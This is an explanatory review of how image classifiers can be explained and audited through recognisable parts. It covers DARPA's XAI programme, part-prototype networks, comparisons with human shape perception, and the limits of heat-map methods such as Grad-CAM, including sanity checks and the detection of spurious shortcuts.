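# Explaining image classifiers by the parts they recognise: debugging, trust and auditability

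## What it means to explain and audit an image classifier by its parts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as a species of bird, a style of architecture or a type of skin lesion. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a person. They are often accurate, but it is nearly always hard to find out why they chose a label. A birdwatcher who identifies a heron can point to its long neck and pointed bill, whereas an ordinary network returns only the word "heron" and a percentage.

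Researchers have therefore built classifiers whose output includes the kind of reasons the birdwatcher gives. These reasons are parts, meaning regions of an object that people can point to and name, such as a wing, an arch or the border of a lesion. Some of these systems introduce the parts only after the network has produced its label, while others compute the label from the parts. Researchers hope that both kinds will allow decisions to be audited, meaning that someone who did not build the model can check what a decision was based on and judge whether that basis is acceptable. An audit is most useful if someone can then correct the fault it reveals.

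### From pixels to a label

A network receives a colour photograph as a table of numbers, three for every pixel. A picture 224 pixels square, a common input size, has about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, across this table. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and keeps the result if it is positive. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives a large number wherever the picture has an edge that matches this pattern.

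The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on through dozens of layers. Along the way the network coarsens the grid, so that each position summarises a larger patch of the photograph. The usual account is that units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, those in the next to more complex structures, and those in the last to abstract concepts. Gunning (2017) sketched this account in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* for the American military research agency DARPA.

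At the end of this stage stands a coarse grid, often seven cells by seven. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that describes the patch beneath it. A common design averages the cells into one vector $v$ and gives each class $c$ a score by a weighted sum:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, v_k + b_c$$

Here $v_k$ is the $k$-th number in the averaged vector, $w_{c,k}$ is its weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest score and rescales the scores into percentages. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the correct label over many thousands of pictures and adjusts all the weights to bring the two closer. Vision transformers, a newer design, combine the patches differently but also end in feature vectors and class scores.

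Anyone who has the weights can calculate exactly how much $v_2$ added to the score for "western grebe", but can't say what $v_2$ stands for. Training rewards correct labels, and nothing in it ties a position in the vector to a beak or an eye. One number may respond to several unrelated things, and the evidence of a single beak may be spread over hundreds of numbers. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) used a bird classifier that was 84% accurate on 200 species and whose last vector had 8,192 numbers. Its example of a literal explanation is that the bird is a western grebe "because filter 2 has a high activation", which may be true but is of no use to a birdwatcher.

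### A cat with fur, whiskers and claws

In August 2016 DARPA invited research teams to work on the problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an earlier set of slides under the same title, Gunning (2016) listed questions that a user should be able to ask a system: why it did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The four-year programme began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation.

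The November 2017 slides describe the goal in terms of parts. Under "Today", a network outputs "This is a cat (p = .93)", while under "Tomorrow" the user learns that it is a cat because "It has fur, whiskers, and claws", and another line introduces a picture of a feature.

The explanation on the cat slide is appealing because everybody knows what whiskers are. But dogs also have fur, whiskers and claws, so it doesn't answer "why not something else?", one of the questions on the same slide. Another slide in the set gives a sample explanation that describes a downy woodpecker as a black and white bird with a red spot on its crown, which fits a male hairy woodpecker, a larger relative, about as well. The cat slide illustrates a goal but doesn't specify the hard part, which is how the words would connect to the calculation that produced .93.

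Correction was an uncertain part of the plan from the start. Gunning's 2016 list of aims ends with conveying how to correct the system's mistakes, followed by "(perhaps)", and the evaluation scheme lists correctability under "Extra Credit". For an auditor, correcting mistakes is closer to the main purpose of explanation.

### Explaining afterwards, or deciding from the explanation

For an audit, it matters a great deal whether the model uses the explanation to make its decision. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after a trained model has made its decision. The best-known kind is the heat map, which colours regions of the image by their estimated importance. An explanation-based model computes its prediction from the same evidence it shows. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues call models that are themselves the explanation "self-interpretable" in *Four Principles of Explainable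 Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 report for the American standards institute NIST.

Two designs classify images by their parts. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), Chen, Li and colleagues introduced a part-prototype network, which adds up the similarities between regions of a new image and prototypes. These prototypes are learned reference vectors that the network displays as patches of training images. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (2021) describes a network that first detects named parts and then computes the class from the list of detected parts.

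An explanation can mention parts without belonging to this second family. Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to write sentences such as one that calls a bird a western grebe because of its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye. The network received the image features and the predicted species, and it learned its phrasing from five descriptions of each photograph, written by people who knew nothing of the classifier. Training also rewarded sentences from which another network could guess the species, which favours distinctive details. That other network guessed correctly 22% of the time. The sentence therefore mentions the red eye because it is visible and typical of grebes, and the eye may or may not have affected the classifier's score. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their sentences justifications, as opposed to introspection. They chose justifications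 because they thought non-experts would find them more useful.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanation is a mistake when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the model completely, she argues, could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an explanation that reproduces most of a model's predictions can misstate how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who read that rule would be misinformed about why the first model flagged him.

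This argument applies most strongly to methods that fit a second model to the outputs of the first. A method that covers part of a picture and records the change in the score does measure the original model, though only at one point. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) treats part-prototype networks as cases where the explanation $e$ is the model $f$ itself, or $e = f$, but qualifies this in two ways. A separate visualisation step produces the picture that shows the user what a prototype stands for, and that step can be unfaithful. The explanation also leaves out the layers that turn pixels into feature vectors. Users can therefore inspect the final sum, but the detectors that feed it are as opaque as those in any other network.

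Researchers disagree about whether such models must also be less accurate. Gunning and Aha see an inherent tension between performance and explainability. They illustrate it with a chart, which they call notional, where deep learning performs best and is the least explainable, and decision trees are at the other end. Rudin objects that the chart's axes have no units and that it is not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But that dataset consisted of tables of records and inspections. For images, she makes the weaker claim that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

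### One decision, the whole model, and the person who relies on it

Phillips and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision or a few, from global ones, which cover the whole model. Audits differ in the same way. A patient who disputes a diagnosis wants to know what that result was based on. A regulator is concerned with what Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a later DARPA presentation, calls defensible "decision patterns", which are visible only across multiple cases.

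Suppose a classifier recognises one species by a photographer's watermark. The watermark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for assigning it. An auditor who checks ten decisions on unmarked photographs will find nothing wrong. An explanation-based model can help because each explanation of a decision is an excerpt from one complete list of parts and weights, which the auditor can read if it is short enough. The auditor still has to run the model on many pictures to learn how often each part changes the decision.

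No explanation can settle whether a cue is improper, because that depends on what the classifier is for. For example, open water behind a bird is good evidence that the bird is a duck, but relying on water is a fault in a system meant to spot ducks on a runway.

The other distinction is between a user's trust and appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to go along with the model, whereas appropriate reliance is countable behaviour, following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose a volunteer sorts 100 photographs of two species with the help of a model that gets 80 of them right. When she sees only the model's label, she overrules it in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 5 of the 80 right ones, and finishes with 85 correct. If persuasive explanations then raised her trust so much that she stopped overruling the model, she would finish with only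 80 correct.

DARPA's studies give some reason to distinguish the two. Turek summarises experiments with 12,700 participants, who preferred systems that explained their decisions. The participants performed better only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting explanations could hold them back. Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the system was wrong, which is when an auditor would want them to. But Nauta and Seifert cite research in which simply having an explanation led people to trust too much. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell which tendency is stronger.

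### Four questions for an explanation by parts

Nauta and Seifert sort the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. For someone auditing a classifier by its parts, four questions carry most of the weight:

1. Faithfulness: did the output depend on the part shown?
2. Shared meaning: does the part mean to the model what it means to a person?
3. Completeness: do the parts shown account for the whole decision?
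4. Usefulness: can a person use them to catch or correct an error?

A model can fail any one of these and pass the rest. For example, a classifier for a nature reserve might have to tell downy from hairy woodpeckers. The downy has a short bill and dark spots on its white outer tail feathers. The hairy's bill is nearly as long as its head, and its outer tail feathers usually lack the spots. For each photograph, the classifier's screen shows a label, outlines the parts the label is based on, and lists the points each part added.

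The screen might list three parts for a downy woodpecker: a short bill, a spotted tail and a red patch on the head. In this example, the bill and tail determined the classification, and the volunteers can catch mistakes by looking at them. The red patch is listed only because written descriptions of the species mention it, and painting it out of the image doesn't change the score. The explanation is complete because it includes every part that affected the decision, but it is unfaithful to the extent that it also lists a part that had no effect. The label may still be correct because, as Phillips and colleagues point out, the accuracy of a decision is separate from the accuracy of its explanation.

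Researchers also test for this by painting parts out. *HOLMES* (2024) presents a post-hoc method that looks for an animal's parts in the picture and masks them one at a time. In a photograph that a network had labelled "jaguar", the method discarded the feet and legs because the regions it had found for them included vegetation and other parts of the animal. Three parts remained: the head, the fur and the tail. Masking the fur or the tail lowered the jaguar score past a set threshold, but masking the head did not, so the explanation leaves out the head, which many people would have named first. Such tests need care because, as Nauta and Seifert note, a picture with a hole in it may resemble nothing in the training data, the outline of the hole can reveal what was there, and hiding one tyre of a car proves little while others are visible.

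An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the classifier and still lack shared meaning, because its words misdescribe what the classifier detects. Suppose that a unit described as "short bill" actually responds to a dark bill against a pale background. Covering the bill lowers the score, as it should, but a long bill against snow also activates the unit. A volunteer who looks at the outlined bill can see that it is long and overrule the label, so the display is still of some use even though its words are wrong.

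One way to check a unit is to collect the image patches that activate it most, add one that doesn't belong, and ask people to find it. In an experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues that Nauta and Seifert describe, 97% to 99% of the answers were correct, but when participants had to name a concept in one word, only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym. Nauta and Seifert suspect that the odd-one-out task was too easy. The task can also mislead an auditor, because the patches can all show short bills while the unit responds to the contrast around them.

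To illustrate completeness, suppose the bill and tail scores both affect the result and both measure what they should, but the network also adds points for a bird feeder in the background, which the screen doesn't show. The network labels a bird a downy woodpecker if its total is above 2. A hairy woodpecker at a feeder gets 0.3 for its bill, 0.2 for its tail and 1.8 for the feeder, so it is mislabelled as a downy with 2.3 points, only 0.5 of which appear on the screen. A volunteer who notices how weak the visible evidence is can still reject the label, but she can't tell the developers what went wrong. If the screen also showed the total, anyone could add up the visible scores and see that 1.8 points were missing.

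A classifier can pass on all three counts and still not help the person using it. Every part listed may have been used, mean what it should and appear with its full share of the score, but a volunteer who has never seen a hairy woodpecker can't judge whether the bill in front of her is short. Or the list may run to sixty parts when she has five seconds for each bird. In a study that Turek reports, radiologists saw example images chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's output than at recognising the condition, so what they learned about the model did not by itself make them good judges of its errors. To correct the model, someone who finds the 1.8 points for the feeder also needs a way to set them to zero, and then has to check that the model still identifies woodpeckers correctly.

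## Silhouettes and cut-up objects: whether networks see parts as people do

An explanation that lists a bill and a tail sounds natural because people give reasons of this kind themselves. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people actually recognise objects by such parts. Most of the evidence suggests that networks with similar accuracy do not, at least the older ones on which researchers built many part-based classifiers.

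### Geons and stored views

The best-known theory of recognition by parts is *Recognition-by-Components*, which the psychologist Irving Biederman published in 1987. He proposed that the visual system splits an object where its outline bends sharply inwards, as it does where a handle joins a mug. It then matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes, such as a brick, a cylinder or a cone, which he called geons. Geons differ in whether their edges are straight or curved, whether those edges are parallel and whether they meet at a point. These properties rarely change when the viewer moves, so a brick is recognisable from almost any angle.

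The relations between geons matter as much as the geons. A curved tube on the side of a cylinder makes a mug, while the same tube arched over the top makes a bucket. Three geons from a set of 24 can be combined in 306 billion ways. If Biederman is right, a list of parts leaves out much of what people recognise, because it doesn't show how the parts fit together.

Biederman tested the theory by erasing bits of line drawings. In one version he removed stretches from the middle of lines, so that a viewer could fill each gap by continuing a straight line or a smooth curve. In the other he removed the corners and inward bends that separate one geon from the next. People could usually name the first kind of drawing but mostly failed with the second, even when they had longer to look. This is good evidence that the joins matter, but weaker evidence for geons in particular, since any theory that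 relies on corners would predict much the same.

Biederman's theory is also least able to explain how people distinguish objects with nearly the same geons, such as an apple and a pear, or a downy and a hairy woodpecker. He accepted that some second process must handle such pairs. Researchers most often try part-based classifiers on this kind of case.

On the rival account, people store several views of an object and compare what they see with the nearest one. Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman (1992) taught people to recognise unfamiliar objects resembling bent paperclips. People made more errors as the test view moved away from the views they had learned, which shouldn't happen if they had extracted a description that holds from every angle. Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein (1993) replied that bent wires have no distinctive geons, and found that rotation had little effect on recognition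 when objects did have them. Both accounts may be right for different kinds of object.

The theory that people recognise things by their separate parts fits faces worst. James Tanaka and Martha Farah (1993) had people learn a set of faces and then pick out one person's nose. They did better when the nose appeared in that person's face than when it appeared alone. Seeing the whole did not help when the faces were scrambled or upside down, or when people had to pick out the door of a house. People can point to and name a nose, but they seem to recognise the face partly as a single pattern.

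Still, nameable parts are related to brain activity. Jozwik and colleagues (2023) found that descriptions of objects in ordinary words accounted for some of the brain activity that the output of neural networks left unexplained. The names of parts and of basic categories contributed most to this advantage.

### Cutting an object at its joints

Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether networks divide objects where people do. They adapted an experiment where people search for a broken object among intact copies of it. People find the search much harder when the break runs between two natural parts than when it cuts through one, which suggests that an object broken between its parts still looks much like the whole.

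A network can't search a display in this way, but every layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how differently the layer responds to two pictures. Let $d_n$ be the distance between the intact object and the object cut at a natural place, and $d_u$ the distance between the intact object and the object cut at an unnatural place. The part processing index is

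$$\frac{d_u - d_n}{d_u + d_n}$$

If $d_u$ is 6 and $d_n$ is 4, the index is 0.2. A positive value matches human perception, because the natural cut changes the object less. If the two distances swap, the index is −0.2.

Jacob and colleagues' main example was VGG-16, a network with thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three layers that combine information from the whole picture. It had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The index became positive in the middle layers and turned negative from about the fourth or fifth block. A copy of VGG-16 with random weights showed no such decline, so training must have caused it. This matters for explanation by parts because designers usually attach the part-based stage to the last convolutional grid, which in VGG-16 comes at the end of the fifth block.

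In a second test, which involved no cuts, Jacob and colleagues tried to use the differences between two objects' parts to predict how different the whole objects are. For people, the prediction works better with natural parts than with arbitrary ones. In VGG-16, natural parts gave little or no advantage, apart from a temporary one in the later layers, and the random copy behaved similarly. The final layers of four other trained networks didn't show the human pattern for parts either.

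The index condenses thousands of units in a layer into one distance, so a layer could contain a good beak detector and still have a negative index because most of its other units respond to something else. Jacob and colleagues also used artificial images, which they defend by noting that people respond sensibly to such images without practice. That defence is fair in a comparison with human vision, but it may be less persuasive to an auditor whose classifier only receives photographs.

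Another of their experiments shows how much the training task matters. In the Thatcher effect, a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but normal when the whole face is inverted. In VGG-16, the effect appeared in some intermediate layers but disappeared by the final ones. In a similar network trained to recognise faces, it grew through the layers and remained strong. An auditor therefore can't assume that a finding about one network holds for another with the same architecture but different training.

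### The smallest picture people can name

In *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues reduced ten pictures of familiar things step by step, either trimming an edge or lowering the resolution, and asked new viewers at each step what the picture showed. More than 14,000 people took part online. The researchers were looking for minimal images, which at least half the viewers could name but which fell below that threshold if reduced any further. Often a barely noticeable trim turned a picture most people could name into one that few could.

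People who recognised a minimal image could also name several details inside it, even though these details were only a few blurred marks, too poor to identify on their own. Recognising the object seems to help people identify its parts, as well as the other way round. Someone who says that a picture shows a horse because of its ears may have recognised the ears because she had already recognised the horse.

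The computer models that Ullman and colleagues tested, including deep networks, did poorly on the minimal images and showed no drop comparable to people's between these and the next smaller versions. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) points out that this comparison was flawed because human responses had determined which patches counted as minimal. The 2021 study instead chose patches using a network's own responses. The network's performance then also fell sharply at the next smaller version, and this difference from people disappeared. People can still name details within a patch, which an ordinary classifier can't do because it outputs only a label for the whole picture.

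### Elephant skin and small crosses

Much of the later research has tried to find out what networks use if they don't use the parts people see. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues made pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always identified the objects by shape, while four networks tended to identify them by texture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

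Silhouettes have no texture inside them, so they test shape more directly. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) rearranged the pieces of silhouettes that a network had labelled correctly. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the network mostly kept its labels. When the researchers kept the overall shape and altered the fine detail of the contour, people could still recognise the objects but the network failed. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) found the same insensitivity to arrangement with animal silhouettes that had been taken apart and reassembled wrongly. The networks in these experiments responded to pieces of outline largely regardless of where the pieces were, although the position of the parts is what distinguishes Biederman's mug from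 his bucket.

In September 2026 a team led by Mugihiko Kato and Biyu He of New York University reported a much larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur without a contour. A third kind filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its details but removed its usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when shown only a silhouette.

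In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on both images and text were generally closer to human accuracy, but lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. According to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026), Biyu He said that today's models are less human-like than people often assume, although they learned from photographs taken by humans.

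The news reports give no scores, but another experiment suggests how large the gap can be. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), people identified the shape correctly in 87% of trials when they had only its outer contour, filled with a conflicting texture. Five leading networks gave the shape's label in 35% of trials and the texture's in 27%. The two tests differed because the researchers told people which cue to use but could not instruct the networks. Even so, the networks' main problem with these pictures was that they recognised neither cue in almost two-fifths of trials, and they matched the shape more often than the texture.

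*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects to testing networks with pictures that force a choice between two cues. Its experiments suppressed one kind of cue at a time and found that convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning short stretches of contour and small forms. The balance also varied by field. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. "Networks use texture" is therefore too simple a summary. When a dermatologist sees a lesion's border outlined, the network may be using the colours along the border and ignoring its form.

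Newer networks do better on some of these tests, and researchers disagree about how far the improvement will go. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the fault lies in the convolutional design and that more data won't remove it. There is evidence against the stronger versions of this pessimism:

- *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) found that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and captions, matched or exceeded human accuracy. CoCa also reproduced the commonest pattern in individual people's results.
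- *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) used pairs of pictures that show different objects but consist of the same patches in a different arrangement. Some recent transformers did well, which they could not have done from the patches alone.
- Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, showed 50 people and 1,038 networks objects broken into fragments of outline. Most of the networks did poorly, and those with the largest training sets came closest to people.
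- Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, made a network rely more on shape by imitating the way children's eyesight develops in the images it learned from.

The anagram result is the most relevant to parts because it shows that a network can learn to use their arrangement, but it doesn't show that the network divides the object into a bill, a wing and a tail. Kato and He's crosses suggest that good results on one test of shape may not carry over to another.

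Human vision may resemble the networks more than people's behaviour suggests. Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, compared natural pictures with scrambled versions that kept the same visual features. People notice the scrambling at once, but neither the networks nor activity in the brain regions that respond to particular object categories distinguished the two kinds of picture. The brain must register the arrangement of features somewhere, but perhaps not in the regions that researchers usually compare with a network's later layers.

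### Human words for a different process

A network doesn't need to work like a brain to be audited. Suppose a classifier separates two woodpeckers by a fine feather pattern that no birdwatcher has ever used. If its explanation shows the pattern and how much it contributed to the score, an auditor can test whether the pattern is reliable and decide whether to accept it. Resemblance to human vision wouldn't be enough for an audit either, because even a birdwatcher can't report everything that led her to call a bird a heron.

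The difficulty arises when an explanation uses the words people use for their own vision to describe a process unlike it. If a screen outlines a bird's bill and labels it "short", a volunteer thinks of the bill's length relative to the head. The network's score might depend only on a few edges inside the outline and stay the same if the bill were attached to the tail, in which case the explanation lacks shared meaning.

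The silhouette experiments suggest how an auditor could test a detector for "short bill": lengthen the bill, change its surface, or move it to the wrong end of the bird, one change at a time, and record how the score changes. The altered pictures have to vary widely. *Five points to check* describes a network that learned to distinguish closed outlines from open ones. Without further training, it worked on many new sets of drawings, as if it had learned what a closed outline is, but it did badly on many others. The bill detector could similarly pass an auditor's first few tests and then fail on photographs taken in the snow.

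## Heat maps and hidden shortcuts: the limits of explaining a network after training

Changing a photograph one detail at a time is slow, so developers who want to know what a network relied on often start with a heat map. A typical heat map takes one forward and one backward pass through the trained network, and anyone can look at the result. Heat maps have revealed some shortcuts that networks had learned, but some methods also produce a convincing outline of a bird when the network's weights are random.

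### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest heat map shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values and $s_c$ is the score for class $c$. If a pixel's gradient is 3, raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. These maps tend to look like scattered specks. They can also miss important parts of the image, because the gradient is close to zero wherever the score has levelled off. For example, if a beak already adds as much to the score as it can, making it slightly darker doesn't change the score.

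Researchers have devised many refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

The best-known method, Grad-CAM, works on the last convolutional grid instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, treat this grid as a stack of feature maps, where $A^k_{ij}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$. The method first gives each feature map a weight, which is its average gradient over all $Z$ cells:

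$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces every negative value with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each two cells by two, and someone wants to know why it classified a bird as a downy woodpecker. The first map responds to a short bill. It has the value 1 at the top left and a weight of 0.5. The second responds to plain white tail feathers, which count against a downy. It has the value 2 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.2.

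$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.4\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The finished heat map highlights the bill and leaves the tail blank, even though the tail almost cancelled out the bill's contribution to the class score. In a network that averages its cells and takes a weighted sum, the values before the final step add up to the class score, apart from a constant, and here they add up to only 0.1.

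Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want to show only what favours the class, and because the maps locate objects less precisely without this step. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. In this example it would show only 0.4 at the bottom right, so an auditor should ask for both maps.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. The map for VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, so one cell may cover the whole head of a bird that is small in the photograph. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed 54 people these maps for two networks that had made the same correct prediction. On a scale from −2 to 2, the participants rated the more accurate network 1.27 points more reliable.

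The evidence that the maps were faithful was weaker. The researchers covered patches of a picture and recorded how the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's map was only 0.25, though this was higher than the 0.17 for guided backpropagation.

### A source tag on pictures of horses

A well-known success of heat maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the model so that the pixels' shares add up to the score.

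The network's heat map centred on the horse and rider, while the older model's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. This suggested that the older model was relying on the tag, and the researchers confirmed it by altering photographs. Removing the tag sharply lowered the older model's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model classified the car as a horse.

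The "Clever Hans" in the title was a horse that seemed to understand human language. He was actually responding to his questioners' facial expressions, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a heat map of a single test picture can be enough to expose a fault like the tag. That is plausible for a small patch of text in a corner, well away from the horse. The deep network had its own shortcut, which was much harder to see. Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the edges of the photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by padding that continued a plain blue sky. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut.

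They found the padding by automatically grouping similar heat maps, so that a person only had to look at a few typical maps for each class. Among the horse pictures, this separated maps centred on a horse and rider, on wooden hurdles, and on the tag in upright and in wide pictures. For aeroplanes, it revealed a group centred on the borders. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

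Selvaraju and colleagues report a case where a heat map also led to a correction. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Grad-CAM's maps centred on faces and hairstyles, and the researchers found that 78% of the pictured doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Changing the data and retraining is slower than editing the parts a model uses.

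### Heat maps from random networks

A heat map that outlines a bird can seem to explain the label "bird" without doing so. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird, and it doesn't involve a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, and devised two tests.

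One test of a heat map replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Another test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If a method gives the same map of a CT scan whether the diagnoses used in training were real or shuffled, the map doesn't explain the diagnosis.

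The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the weights were randomised. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost at once, but the bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture.

Guided Grad-CAM's failure is a problem because people had used its maps to judge which of two networks was more reliable. Grad-CAM's pass isn't clear-cut, because on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

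Other researchers dispute what the tests show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures used. If a photograph contains only a bird, a good explanation and an edge detector will both outline it. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object and a network trained to label just one of them. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted the correct object and its maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random one.

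Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising a network from the output downwards leaves the strongest responses in the lower layers in place, so even a correct map should stay partly the same. Several of them helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation and so have a stake in the question, but their point is reasonable.

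A method that fails the test is therefore suspect but not necessarily useless. Passing shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map could still highlight the wrong region. Researchers sometimes claim that a pass shows more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new model, found that randomising the weights greatly changed its maps, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

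### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An auditor usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by training networks on pictures in which they had planted shortcuts. In one task, a network sorted hand X-rays into five bone-age groups, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the pre-puberty group's training pictures. Other networks learned from pictures with added stripes or a blurred background.

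To check that a network relied on the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures moved to the shortcut's class, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved for any of the cues.

When a picture contained the tag and the researchers knew to look for it, the heat maps of faulty networks usually highlighted it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when a clean network did not use it, which could lead an auditor to reject a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that maps of pictures without the tag gave no reliable sign of a fault. The blurred background was hard to detect in the maps even when the researchers looked for it.

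The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only a faulty network's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. For those shown SmoothGrad heat maps, the median was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model.

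The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept the user has chosen beforehand. The study did not include Grad-CAM, which might have done better or worse.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures in this study were hard to interpret. When they tested one of the measures, an ideal heat map that marked the shortcut perfectly scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure couldn't distinguish the best possible explanation from a useless one. The criticism doesn't affect the experiment with 200 people, which didn't use this measure.

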